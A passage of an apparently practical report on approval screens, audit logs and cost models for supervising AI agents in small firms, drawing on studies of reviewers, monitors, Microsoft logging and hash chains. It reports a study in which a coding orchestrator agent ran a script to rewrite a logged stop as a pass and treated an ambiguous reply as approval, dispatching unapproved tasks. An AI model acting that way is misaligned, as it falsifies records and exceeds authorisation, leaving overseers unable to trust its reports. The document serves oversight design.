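The evidence that the rearrangement reduced harmful approvals is weak. After adjustment, the estimated reduction was 7.9 points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so it may have helped a lot or not at all. The evidence that it saved time is a little better. The estimated saving was about five seconds per decision, although the interval only just excludes zero.

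An earlier series of small studies also found a gain in speed without a clear gain in accuracy. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 people to check an agent's answers. With a redesigned screen that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In Hossain and colleagues' study, by contrast, confidence matched accuracy somewhat better with the rearranged screen than with the log. Both studies are too small to settle whether a clear summary makes people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues also gave their volunteers only correct summaries, and a wrong one might persuade people to approve something they would otherwise have questioned.

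The third screen repeated the user's instruction and the first two didn't, so part of the larger gain from information may come simply from telling reviewers what the rule was. Seeing the instruction may help an owner who typed "totals only" ten minutes ago less than an employee who approves requests on the owner's behalf and may never have seen it.

### What the better screen costs

People took twice as long with the fuller screen as with the short description, and they approved 85.8% of legitimate requests instead of 91.7%. That difference is seven requests out of 120, which could be chance with only 20 people per screen. If it isn't chance, it would matter in a real firm, where agents break the rules less than half the time and a larger share of requests is legitimate than in the experiment.

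Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and the study's rates carry over. People would approve 11 harmful requests with the short description and about five with the last screen, but false rejections would rise from about 82 to about 139. That is roughly nine extra false rejections for each additional harmful request stopped, which is worthwhile for large bank transfers but not for calendar invitations.

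The rates would probably differ where harmful requests are rarer. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers met a harmful request every second time, so they had a reason to keep checking. A reviewer who has seen 49 good requests in a row may stop checking, as the Claude Code testers seem to have done. A later calculation shows the financial effect of such rates on a twelve-person firm.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

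The rearranged screen did no better than the log on one kind of request, where the violation depended on a link that ran through several steps. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with each screen. The numbers are tiny, but Hossain and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: a single sentence may be too short to explain a file built from a second file that was itself built from a third.

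Some harm involves no file. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) describe a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. It makes three $90 purchases in one day, each within the first limit, but the $270 total exceeds the second. If the software checks only individual purchases, it won't stop the third.

They also describe a check that runs too early. An insurer requires a manager to review any customer with past losses above $250,000. The first document shows $210,000, so the workflow skips the manager. A later document adds $75,000, but the check has already run. In another of their examples, an application with three or more warnings should go to a senior person. One application starts with four, but successive steps merge one, remove a second as a duplicate and dismiss a third as too small. The final check counts one warning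 and lets the application through.

The paper uses invented examples rather than measurements, so it can't show how often this happens. Three of its four authors give addresses at runctrl.ai. The remedies are still sensible, and those for the first two problems take little effort. Software can add up the day's spending before each purchase and repeat the insurer's check just before the quote goes out. For the third problem, it can count the original warnings instead of those that remain.

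Other combinations are harder to put into a rule. *SEAM* (2026) is a set of test tasks for agents in which the instruction and each screen are harmless alone but harmful together. An office version might involve a customer's record that mentions a nut allergy, a supplier's page that lists almonds in a gift hamper, and an order that sends the hamper to that customer. The approval request would show a hamper, a price and an address. The reviewer could catch the problem only if they remembered the allergy or the software showed both facts on the screen.

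In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and fixed the agents' mistakes. They finished 13.54% sooner with checks at chosen points along the way than with one check at the end, and 39 of them preferred the earlier checks. The study was about saving time on mistakes people could fix, so it doesn't show that earlier checks prevent irreversible harm. Such checks might still help in the invoice case, where a reviewer who opened report.csv when the agent created it would see rows of invoices instead of a few totals.

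A program can also do some of this work without a person. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does and tracks which data each file came from. They tested it with two small language models on tasks that included malicious content. Without the monitor, one model carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 malicious runs. When the monitor could block actions, the model did so in six, and the number of legitimate tasks it completed dropped only from 104 to 100.

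But the monitor needs a complete record. When the researchers removed some of the data it relied on and had it block anything it couldn't assess, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks finished. A small firm whose agent works across four unconnected services is unlikely to have such a record.

### Rewriting one approval message

Approval messages in existing products can be as bare as "Allow this action?", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Adding the raw text of the command rarely helps someone without technical training.

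Suppose the lamp shop's owner tells an agent to send the accountant the quarter's refund totals, without customer details. The agent exports the refund list, attaches it to an email and asks for approval. The owner's phone shows "The agent wants to use Send_Email", with two buttons. The two experiments suggest something closer to this:

| Part of the message | What the owner sees |
|---|---|
| Your instruction | "Send the accountant the refund totals for the quarter. No customer details." |
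| Exact action | Email refunds_q3.csv to J. Patel, Harrow Accounts, at the saved address |
| Where the file came from | Exported from the order records at 14:05; 41 rows; columns for name, address, order and amount |
| Can you undo it? | No |
| Result | The accountant would receive the names and addresses of 41 customers |
| Choices | Open the file, send, or don't send |

The owner can now see the conflict between the instruction and the result without knowing what a CSV file is. The "result" line comes just before the buttons, as it did on Hossain and colleagues' screen. The line about undoing the action is based on Salerno and colleagues' suggestion that approval requests should show whether the user can recover from a mistake, but neither experiment tested it.

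The agent shouldn't write this message, because it has mistaken the file for totals, or been misled about it, and would probably describe it as totals. The workflow can copy the instruction from the owner's original request and take the recipient and attachment from the email step. A short script can count the attachment's rows and list its column headings.

The script wouldn't notice a customer's name typed into a column called "notes", and it might not be able to read a PDF. If it can't read a file, the message should say "Contents not checked", because a blank line would look as if the script had found no problems. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues' monitor reports missing evidence separately from "allowed" and "forbidden".

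For a refund, the useful history is the customer's earlier refunds. When the agent proposes a third £15 refund to one customer, the message could read "Third refund to this customer this month, £45 in total".

In the experiment, the most detailed screen took 17 seconds longer to review than the short description. That adds less than a minute a day for three requests but 28 minutes for 100, and the owner would probably stop reading well before the end. A narrow standing rule is better for routine emails to known addresses, with the full message shown only for emails involving new recipients, attachments or money.

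Nobody has tested this particular message. The shop's owner could do so on an ordinary afternoon by asking the agent to prepare a file of invented customer names, addressed to a spare mailbox, and seeing whether the employee on duty refuses to send it.

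## Microsoft's audit logs: what they record and what they cost

When a reviewer approves a harmful action, the firm may discover it only from a log. Many small firms already have a log by default, because Microsoft records much of what people and AI agents do in its business software. How long Microsoft keeps those records depends partly on what the firm pays.

### The email intrusion of 2023

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that identify legitimate users. The State Department was the first victim to notice, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry.

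The department's security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log of mailbox access for unusual activity. It went off on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. Only customers with Microsoft's premium audit service could see the log, and the department had bought a licence that included it.

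The cheaper service also kept records for less time. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023), Microsoft advised customers to check their logs from April 2021 onwards. When it gave this advice, customers on the cheaper E3 plan could look back only to June 2023, and those on the top E5 plan only to September 2022. The board found that Microsoft itself lacked the logs to establish how or when the hackers had stolen the key.

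In July 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* announced that the standard service would include email-access records and more than 30 other types of log at no extra cost. Microsoft also extended the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board later recommended that all cloud providers stop charging extra for detailed security logs.

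Mailboxes with customised audit settings didn't get the new logs automatically, so Microsoft (2024) told their administrators to reset the settings or add the logs by hand. A firm can check that a mailbox is recording the new events by opening an email and searching the log for that event the next day. The log won't raise an alarm by itself. The State Department had a team that wrote the alert and followed it up, but a five-person firm has no such team.

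### What Purview, Copilot and Dataverse record

Microsoft's main audit log is in the Audit section of Purview, its set of tools for overseeing a firm's data. The basic version, Audit (Standard), is on by default. CIAOPS's *Copilot audit logs in Purview* (2026) explains that the same setting also turns on logging for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

According to Microsoft, a Copilot audit record includes the user, the time and the application. It can also include the name and version of the agent and of the model. It lists the files and emails that Copilot accessed, whether Copilot read, created or modified each one, and whether the action succeeded. A separate field marks any source in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection attack. Microsoft lists no common field for the name of a person who approved an action.

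These records can be incomplete. According to *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 IT Pros, 2025), Microsoft has fixed a fault, reported in August 2025, that left gaps in Copilot's records of access to SharePoint files.

Dataverse is the database behind many apps built with Microsoft's Power Platform, which includes Power Automate. Microsoft's *Dataverse Auditing* describes records that distinguish an AI agent's changes from a person's. If a chatbot updates a customer's preferences, an administrator can see the update, which agent made it, which columns changed and when. An administrator has to turn this auditing on, and can then also find the events in Purview.

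To record interactions with non-Microsoft AI apps, a firm must first enable a paid service, and Microsoft charges for each record. If the lamp shop's agent runs in n8n on another company's model, Purview may record an email the agent sends from the shop's Outlook account, but it won't record a refund the agent issues through an outside payment service.

### Six months or longer

| | Audit (Standard) | Audit (Premium) |
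|---|---|---|
| Email, shared files and account records | 180 days | One year |
| Copilot records | 180 days | 180 days, unless an administrator sets a longer period |
| Longest possible retention | 180 days | One year, or ten with a further add-on for each user |
| Export to a spreadsheet | Yes | Yes |
| Cost | Included in Microsoft 365 plans | Included in E5; an add-on for smaller plans |

*Control 3.1*, a guide to Copilot logging for financial firms, warns that the one-year retention default doesn't cover Copilot, so a firm that upgrades for its AI records must also create a retention policy for them.

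Redress Compliance, a consultancy, lists the Purview Suite add-on, which includes Audit (Premium), at $12 per user per month. For the lamp shop's five staff, that would be $720 a year. Retention follows each user's licence, so the shop might need to upgrade only the account its agent uses, for $144 a year. Redress Compliance says the add-on requires an E3 plan, but CIAOPS's *Microsoft Purview Audit (Premium) for SMBs on Microsoft 365 Business Premium* suggests it as an upgrade from the small-business plan. The shop should confirm the price and eligibility before budgeting with either figure.

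Upgrading a licence after something has gone wrong doesn't help much, because Microsoft sets each record's expiry date when it adds the record to the log. Later changes to the licence or policy don't alter that date.

The shop can avoid the upgrade by exporting its records to a spreadsheet every three months. Six months between exports would be slightly too long, because it is usually more than 180 days.

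For workflows in n8n, Zapier or Make, the owner needs to check how long the plan keeps execution history and whether it allows exports. An advertised "audit log" may record account changes, such as who edited a workflow, rather than the refunds the workflow issued. The owner can instead add a step that writes a row to a separate table whenever the workflow acts. Writing one row before the action and another after it is safer, because if the workflow crashes in between, the unmatched first row identifies the action to check.

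### One log entry for a changed address

Suppose a customer asks the lamp shop to deliver future orders to her new flat but to keep sending invoices to her office. The shop's agent proposes the change, an employee approves it, and the log gains this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Customer's email to the support inbox, 6 May 2026, 10:01 |
| Agent and model | Customer-records agent, version 14, with the exact version of its language model |
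| Input | Reference to the stored email, no. 55120 |
| Proposed action | Change delivery address from 14 Mill Lane to 9 Quay Street |
| Approver | D. Shah, through own login, 10:20 |
| Actual action | Changed delivery address and billing address to 9 Quay Street, 10:21 |
| Result | Database confirmed changes to two fields |
| How to undo it | Restore 14 Mill Lane as the billing address, unless someone has changed it since |

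The proposed and actual actions differ because a setting in the customer database copies any new delivery address into the billing field. If the log recorded only what the employee approved, the entry would look correct. The workflow should therefore record the actual action from the database after the change, not from the agent's request.

The exact model version matters if the shop wants to know whether other records have the same problem, because a workflow set to use a supplier's latest model may run on a different model in June than in May. In this case, the proposal was right, so the version would help rule out the model as the cause.

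On 20 November, the customer complains that her invoices have been going to her flat. Even if the execution history still includes the run, the owner may see only the email, the model's output and the word "success" beside the database step. The owner might not know who approved the change, what the billing address was before, or whether an employee had changed it by hand in the summer. To find out about a manual change, the owner needs a log of the database itself that records people's edits as well as the agent's.

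Any Purview record of the change under Audit (Standard) would have expired on 2 November.

### How a hash chain reveals an edited entry

A log is less useful as evidence if someone can change it unnoticed. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft internet standard for logging what agents do, proposes a hash chain to expose such changes. The chain uses the same kind of content hash that a guarded commit uses to match a payment to its approval.

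1. The software writes an entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the next entry, so the next entry's own hash depends on it.
3. To check the log, someone recalculates each hash and compares it with the copy in the entry that follows.

If an employee later changes the approver's name in entry 40, that entry's hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. Correcting the copy changes entry 41, so its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 42, and so on to the end of the log.

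Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recalculate all the later hashes, which would take about a second for 10,000 entries at the speeds Sharif reports. The defence is to keep a recent hash somewhere that person can't reach. For example, the software could email the latest hash to the shop's accountant every Friday. If someone then rewrote an entry from before Friday, the chain would no longer match the accountant's copy. They could still rewrite entries made since Friday without being detected, or delete the newest ones without breaking the chain.

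A hash chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action. If the agent issues a refund without logging it, the chain stays intact, but the payment service's records would reveal the refund.

For most small firms, a weekly copy of the log in a separate account is probably better. It takes less engineering and, unlike a hash, shows what an altered entry used to contain.

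### A coding agent that kept its own log

In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied what happened when an agent logged its own work. They had used Claude Code for nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including programs, books and the paper itself. An orchestrator agent gave tasks to other agents and listed the files each could change. After each block of tasks, it compared the project folder with an earlier inventory and recorded the result. Its instructions were to stop if it found any undeclared change.

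The logs contained 247 checks. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped because of them in four. The records were good enough to trace the causes of all 11:

- A file-syncing program caused six.
- The orchestrator made three at the researchers' request or with their authorisation, although in one case the logs disagree about whether there was a request.
- A command that checked finished work rebuilt some files that its task hadn't listed.
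- One agent ran an extra check on its own initiative and left files behind.

A small firm that monitors a synced folder should expect similar false alarms. Abdo and Brom suggest listing the known outside programs in advance and comparing the contents of files instead of their sizes and dates, but they haven't tested this.

There were more than 11 undeclared changes. When the researchers read every row, they found others in checks that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. They gave examples but no total, because some cases depended on whether a change they had authorised counted as undeclared.

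In one case, the orchestrator logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to rewrite it as a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the stop remained in the log, but work continued. The researchers read this case in both the log and Claude Code's session transcript. If the rewrite had succeeded and there had been no transcript, the entry would have looked like any other pass.

The records also show how an agent can mistake an instruction for approval. The orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's original figures or replace them. The researchers replied by asking it to redo "the changes related to the author, etc." The orchestrator treated this as consent and added four tasks to the approved list. Another agent warned that nobody had approved them, but the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them out within two minutes. A log that contained only "user approved" would have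 hidden the misunderstanding, so the person's exact words or the button they pressed are worth recording.

The researchers saved only 38 inventories, from whole rounds of work rather than individual checks, so nobody can repeat the 247 comparisons. Three projects had no transcripts. The study had no comparable work without the controls, so it can't show whether they prevented any unwanted changes. Claude Code did much of the analysis of logs it had written itself, and no second person checked how it classified the cases.

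The lamp shop can avoid the first of these problems by saving the evidence along with the verdict. "Refund checked: correct" is weak evidence if the agent wrote it, but someone can repeat the check if the shop also saves the payment service's reference number and the amount it returned.

### The draft standard for agent logs

Sharif's draft addresses this weakness with five trust levels, which describe how well others have verified an agent's identity. At the two lowest levels, the agent may write its own log. At higher levels, a separate program should write it. A competing draft, *AGTP-LOG* (2026), has the log's operator sign each entry with a key the agent doesn't control.

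The draft requires 12 fields in every entry, including the time, the agent's version, the kind of action and its outcome. It also requires each entry to show whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. An entry written before the action can show that a decision came first, which isn't possible with one written only afterwards.

The required fields leave out some information that would be useful to a small firm. The model's version is optional. There is a field for a person who intervened in an action or overrode it, but no dedicated field for ordinary approval or for how to undo the action. In Sharif's worked example, an agent transfers £500 after an entry marked "approve", with a confidence of 0.97. The agent made that decision itself, but someone skimming the log could easily think a person had made it.

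The logs take up little storage. Sharif estimates that an entry with optional fields takes up to 2,000 bytes. At that size, 100 actions a day with two entries each would produce about 146 megabytes a year.

Sharif's document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. None of the task force's working groups has adopted it, so it isn't an established standard. The latest version is dated 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027 unless something replaces it. It still gives August 2026 as the start date for the AI Act's logging rules, although the Omnibus postponed them in July 2026.

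A supplier that advertises compliance with the draft is therefore following one person's proposal. The proposal may be sensible, but the owner should ask to see a sample entry.

### What to keep, and who can read it

Full prompts are often the best evidence of why an agent acted, but they are also the most sensitive part of a log. A prompt about a late return might include the customer's whole email, which explains an illness or a death in the family. If the workflow logs the prompt, the shop has another copy of the email to protect, and to find and delete if the customer asks.

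For agents made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft puts only a reference number for the conversation in the audit log. According to Microsoft, compliance managers can view the text in another part of Purview, and the firm can use retention policies to stop Microsoft keeping it. The lamp shop can similarly log a reference to the email, as in the address example, and leave the email in the inbox.

The reference stops being useful when someone deletes the email. Sharif proposes logging a hash of the input and keeping any raw text in a separate system. The hash can later confirm that a surviving copy matches what the agent read, but it can't restore the text if no copy survives.

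Hashing doesn't always hide personal data either. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts between one penny and £1,000. At Sharif's figure of 0.01 milliseconds per hash, a computer could hash them all in about a second and find the match. Someone with a list of every address in a town could easily identify a hashed address in the same way, so a firm should treat a hash of a customer's address as personal data.

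When a firm has to delete an entry, Sharif's draft replaces it with a note giving the time and reason, and keeps the original hash so the rest of the chain can still pass its checks. Someone could hide a bad approval by deleting the entry and giving privacy as the reason. The firm could require a second person to agree to each deletion.

For systems outside the AI Act's high-risk class, the draft recommends keeping entries for at least six months. A small firm can use different periods for different kinds of data. The lamp shop might delete prompts after 60 days, because most complaints about a reply arrive quickly, and keep the basic entries until it has finished the year's accounts. The shop needs the old address in the log to undo the change, but it can remove the address once nobody is likely to ask for that. Microsoft lets Dataverse administrators set a separate retention period for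 each table, and its example keeps personnel logs for seven years and deletes marketing logs sooner.

Fewer people should have access to a log than to the records themselves, because a log combines many customers' data and also shows how employees work. It might show, for example, that one employee approves every refund within three seconds. Sharif recommends replacing the reviewer's name with a pseudonym or job title, but in a five-person shop everyone would still know who the reviewer was.

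According to CIAOPS, a person needs one of two audit roles to search the log in Purview. The shop could give the view-only role to the owner and the bookkeeper. Its agent shouldn't have either role, because it might quote one customer's details in a reply to another. The agent also shouldn't run under a Dataverse administrator's account, which can delete the audit records for a whole table.

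## Supplier payments at a twelve-person firm: a worked cost calculation

A hypothetical wholesaler of catering equipment has twelve staff. Its AI agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches them with orders and proposes about 400 payments a month. The office manager could approve every payment, approve only the riskier ones, or check the log after the agent has paid. The firm's costs are invented, but the figures for how well and how quickly people review requests come from experiments.

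### The formula

An approval gate makes financial sense if it prevents more losses than it costs to run. Its yearly net benefit is:

**N[p·d·L − t·w − (1 − p)·f·c] − F**

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for this firm |
|---|---|---|
| N | Payments a year | 4,800 |
| p | Share of payments that are harmful | 0.5%, or 24 a year |
| d | Catch rate | Depends on the approval screen |
| L | Average loss from a harmful payment, after any recovery | $600 |
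| t | Review time per payment, in hours | Depends on the approval screen |
| w | Cost of an hour of the reviewer's time | $40 |
| f | Share of legitimate payments the reviewer rejects | Depends on the approval screen |
| c | Cost of each false rejection | $3.33, or five minutes of staff time |
| F | Fixed yearly cost of the gate | Left out at first |

The terms in brackets are the average loss prevented per payment, the cost of reviewing the payment and the average cost of false rejections. A harmful payment can be a mistake, such as paying an invoice twice, or a fraud. With no gate, the firm would lose 24 × $600, or $14,400 a year.

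The first column below uses the short description that Hossain and colleagues tested, and the second uses the fuller screen they tested. The third keeps the short description's review time and false rejections but uses the testers' catch rate from Anthropic's Claude Code study.

| | Short description | Fuller screen | Short description, low catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 45% | 75.8% | 13.6% |
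| False-rejection rate | 8.3% | 14.2% | 8.3% |
| Review time | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds | 16.3 seconds |
| Losses prevented | $6,480 | $10,920 | $1,956 |
| Cost of reviewing | $869 | $1,771 | $869 |
| Cost of false rejections | $1,327 | $2,255 | $1,327 |
| Net benefit before F | $4,284 | $6,894 | −$240 |

The fuller screen's longer reviews and additional false rejections cost another $1,830 a year, but it stops about seven more harmful payments, worth $4,440.

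Fixed costs (F) reduce all three results by the same amount. If the firm spends 15 hours setting up and testing the gate and $50 a month on software, F is $1,200 in the first year and $600 a year after that. With the fuller screen, the firm would still gain about $5,690 in the first year.

### How far to trust the rates

The result depends most on the catch rate, which is the input the firm knows least about. Before fixed costs, the short description breaks even at a catch rate of about 15%, and the fuller screen at 28%. The Claude Code testers had a catch rate below both.

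Neither experiment tested people paying their own firm's suppliers. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were harmful, compared with one in 200 at the wholesaler. The office manager may therefore catch fewer than 75.8% of harmful requests, despite knowing the suppliers and having to explain a missing $600.

Someone who expects nearly every request to be legitimate is also likely to reject fewer good ones, so the cost of false rejections could fall along with the catch rate. But each false rejection might cost more than five minutes' wages if it delays a delivery or annoys a supplier. With the fuller screen on every payment, the gain disappears once a false rejection costs about $13.50, or 20 minutes of staff time.

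The review times are medians, which probably understate the total time because a few difficult invoices can take several minutes each. Volunteers also found the fuller screen more tiring, rating its workload at 43.0 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.3 for the short description.

### Reviewing one payment in ten

The firm could require approval only for payments to new suppliers, payments to changed bank accounts and unusually large amounts. If these come to 480 payments a year and account for 80% of the expected losses, they would include about 19 of the 24 harmful payments, and the manager would see roughly two requests a day instead of 19.

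With the fuller screen, this selective gate would prevent $8,736 of losses. Reviews would cost $177 and false rejections $218, leaving a gain of about $8,340 before fixed costs. Checking the other 4,320 payments would prevent another $2,184 of losses but cost $3,631, so reviewing everything would gain the firm about $1,450 less.

A poor reviewer also reduces the selective gate's benefit much less. Even at the Claude Code testers' catch rate, the gate would produce a gain of about $1,170, assuming the fuller screen's costs.

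The 80% is an assumption, and a firm could easily choose the wrong payments. The selective gate does better than reviewing everything only if the chosen 480 payments carry more than about two-thirds of the expected losses. A rule about new bank details would miss duplicate payments, which usually go to a known supplier's usual account for a normal amount. Software can find many of these duplicates by comparing invoice numbers and amounts, which leaves the manager to judge the changed accounts.

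### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

The calculation so far assumes that the manager's catch rate stays the same however many payments need approval. Emre Turan's June 2026 simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* drops that assumption. It uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, each with a risk score from fixed rules or a language model. Actions below a chosen score run automatically, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer.

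The reviewer's reliability, r, depends on the number of requests reviewed so far, ℓ:

**r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))**

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests they can handle before their reliability starts to fall. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance of catching one then falls to 60% at the 45th request and 20% at the 65th, and stays at 20% after that.

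A dangerous action can get through because its score was too low to trigger a review, or because the reviewer was too tired to catch it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first failure but increases the second.

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions reviewed at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that get through at that setting | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
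|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges that this pattern follows from the model's assumption that the reviewer tires, and that nobody has fitted the reliability curve to real reviewers. The failure rates are high partly because the set of actions was deliberately difficult, but the model also assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes a mistake, which lowers the rates.

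Turan also says the framework is for subjective judgements and doesn't apply where the truth eventually comes out, as with banking fraud. In those cases, a firm can compare the software's and the reviewer's decisions with what happened. For most payments, the wholesaler will eventually learn whether it paid correctly, so it should use its own results once it has enough of them.

The fatigue formula can still illustrate how the manager's routine might matter. If capacity is 25 and the manager recovers overnight, reviewing 19 payments a day causes no fatigue. If the manager saves the week's 96 payments for Friday afternoon, average reliability falls to 57%. At that reliability, the fuller screen's catch rate drops from 75.8% to about 43%, and the yearly gain from reviewing everything drops from $6,890 to about $2,210. The selective gate would produce about ten requests by Friday, well within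 capacity.

### Testing the losses against fraud data

The assumed loss of $14,400 a year also needs checking. Official fraud figures suggest that a typical small firm would lose less than that to fraud alone.

In an invoice or mandate scam, a criminal persuades someone to redirect a genuine payment to the criminal's account. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) records 1,217 such cases on business accounts in 2025. The victims lost £28.0 million across 2,092 payments and got £10.6 million back, an average net loss of about £8,300 per payment. Cases and losses were lower than in 2024.

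Some other sources give higher averages. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, with an average loss of about $123,000 before any recovery. Enterprise Nation's *Home Office warns small firms are being hit by fraud* gives an average of more than £47,000 for 83 invoice frauds reported in September 2025. Businesses may be less likely to report small losses, which would raise these averages.

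A single fraud can therefore cost far more than $600, but frauds are much rarer than one payment in 200. If the wholesaler lost $20,000 to a fraud every five years, fraud would account for $4,000 of its $14,400 yearly loss. The remaining harmful payments would cost about $440 each.

A survey gives a better idea of losses across ordinary firms, including those that never report fraud. *Economic Crime Survey 2024* (Shah, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Home Office, covered 3,477 UK businesses with employees. Over a year, 11% encountered fake invoices and 7% encountered mandate fraud, including failed attempts. Among micro and small businesses that had experienced any kind of fraud, the average yearly cost was £1,960, including staff time, while the median was £100.

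About 27% of all businesses had experienced fraud. Multiplying the £1,960 by that share gives an average loss of roughly £530 a year per small firm. Before fixed costs, the wholesaler's selective gate breaks even at expected losses of about $650 a year, and the fuller screen on every payment breaks even at about $5,300. Average fraud losses would barely justify the selective gate and would fall far short of justifying the fuller screen.

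The survey measures losses that remained after firms' existing checks, so it doesn't settle the question. An agent that pays without any review might be easier to deceive than a bookkeeper. The survey could also miss undetected frauds and rare, very large ones.

Australian figures also show that many attempts fail. According to SPLASH Magazine's *Small business alert* (2026), small businesses made 2,228 scam reports, but only 287 businesses lost money. They lost A$9.5 million in total, of which A$6.2 million went to investment scams. False billing was the most common scam, but it accounted for at most the remaining A$3.3 million.

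### Ordinary payment errors

Most of the assumed $14,400 would have to come from mistakes. Perry Wiggins, chief financial officer of the benchmarking organisation APQC, reports in *Metric of the month detect and prevent duplicate or erroneous payments* that 0.8% of payments are duplicate or erroneous at top-performing organisations and 2% at the bottom performers. At those rates, the wholesaler would make 38 to 96 such payments a year, so the assumed 0.5% isn't obviously too high.

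*Finding and correcting erroneous payments* reports another set of APQC figures, in which 98% of payments are error-free at top performers and 88% at bottom performers. But these figures count late payments as errors, and an approval gate can't prevent lateness and may cause it, so they aren't a good estimate of p.

The cost of each mistake is less certain. A supplier will often return a duplicate payment or deduct it from the next invoice, so the firm loses some time but recovers most of its money. If 0.8% of payments are wrong and each mistake costs $100 after recovery, the firm loses about $1,110 a year by reviewing every payment with the fuller screen, but still gains about $1,940 with a selective gate that covers 80% of the losses.

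The wholesaler could estimate its own losses by having the agent prepare payments for three months while a person checks and sends them. At an error rate of 0.5%, it should expect about six harmful payments among 1,200. One month would be too short, because there is about a 13% chance that 400 payments would contain no errors. The firm would learn very little about rare frauds even in three months. For each error, the manager should also note the amount and whether the firm could probably have recovered it.

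### Caps, drafts and delays

A spending cap costs almost nothing to operate and is particularly useful against rare, large losses. The cost formula gives the same annual cost for 24 losses of $600 every year as for one loss of $144,000 every ten years. A firm with $50,000 in the bank could survive the small losses but perhaps not the large one, so it may reasonably pay more to protect against a large fraud than the formula alone would justify.

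The wholesaler might limit its agent to $5,000 per payment and $15,000 per day. If 100 payments a year exceed the per-payment limit and the manager takes five minutes to make each one by hand, that limit costs $333 a year. The daily limit matters because a criminal can ask for several payments. Business victims in UK Finance's figures made an average of 1.7 payments per case. But the limits won't stop a $600 duplicate payment, and the manager could still be fooled into making a large payment by hand.

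With draft-only access, a person must release every payment. If the manager reads each of the 4,800 drafts as carefully as the fuller approval screen, the work takes 44 hours a year, the same as a gate on every payment. Releasing a day's 19 drafts with one click takes much less time, but the manager may look only at the total. Draft-only access is most useful where the workflow software can't enforce a gate, or while the firm is still measuring the agent's errors.

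The firm could also delay payments to new or changed accounts by 24 hours and send the manager a daily list of them. If the manager spends a minute a day on the list and spots 20% of the harmful payments, the delay prevents $2,304 of losses and costs $167. The 20% is a guess. On these figures, the delay takes about as much of the manager's time as the selective gate and yields roughly a quarter of the gain. Combining the two makes more sense, because the money then stays in the firm's bank for a day after the manager approves a changed account, and the supplier has time to return a phone call.

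A delay is also better than confirmation only at the end of a task, which Zhou and colleagues describe as the dominant approach in current agents. By the time a supplier payment task ends, the money has normally left.

### What a log is worth

An audit log needs a separate calculation. Its yearly value is the investigation time it saves, the extra money it helps recover and the disputes it settles, minus the cost of setup, maintenance and storage or a subscription.

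Even with the selective gate and the fuller screen, about nine harmful payments a year would get through, costing $5,664. The following estimate assumes that the log saves half an hour on each of these payments, helps the firm recover another fifth of the money, and saves three hours in each of two supplier disputes.

| | Yearly value or cost |
|---|---|
| Investigation time saved | $189 |
| Extra money recovered | $1,133 |
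| Time saved in disputes | $240 |
| Ten hours of set-up, first year only | −$400 |
| Half an hour a month comparing the log with bank statements | −$240 |
| Subscription, using the price of one upgraded Microsoft licence | −$144 |
| **Net benefit, first year** | **$778** |

In later years the gain would be $1,178. Nearly all of it would come from the extra money recovered using the log. Without that money, the firm would lose $355 in the first year and gain only $45 a year afterwards.

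The survey by Shah and colleagues suggests that a log usually saves little staff time, since it can't save more than the firm would otherwise spend on investigation. Micro and small businesses that had experienced fraud spent an average of £406 in staff time on it over the year, and the median was £50.

More money is at stake in recovery. Businesses in the survey recovered 58% of the money that fraudsters took. The FBI's recovery team also froze 58% of the money in the 3,900 cases it handled in 2025, though freezing money isn't the same as returning it. The FBI advises victims to contact their bank immediately and include the full transaction details in their complaint. A log could help the wholesaler find those details and identify other payments to the same account.

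A log may still contribute little to that 58%, because the bank already has the date, amount and destination. In the survey, 14% of victims learned of their most recent fraud from a bank or insurer and 12% from checking statements or invoices. The log is mainly useful because it can show which email led to the new account number and who approved the change, but a monthly check may be too late to help with a fraud.

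Recovering duplicate payments is less urgent. The Washington State Auditor's Office's *Paying vendors twice is a problem* describes specialist auditors who look for duplicates and charge only if they find some. Its advice is for local governments, and a twelve-person firm may be too small to interest such an auditor. Good records would still make the same search easier for the firm's own bookkeeper.

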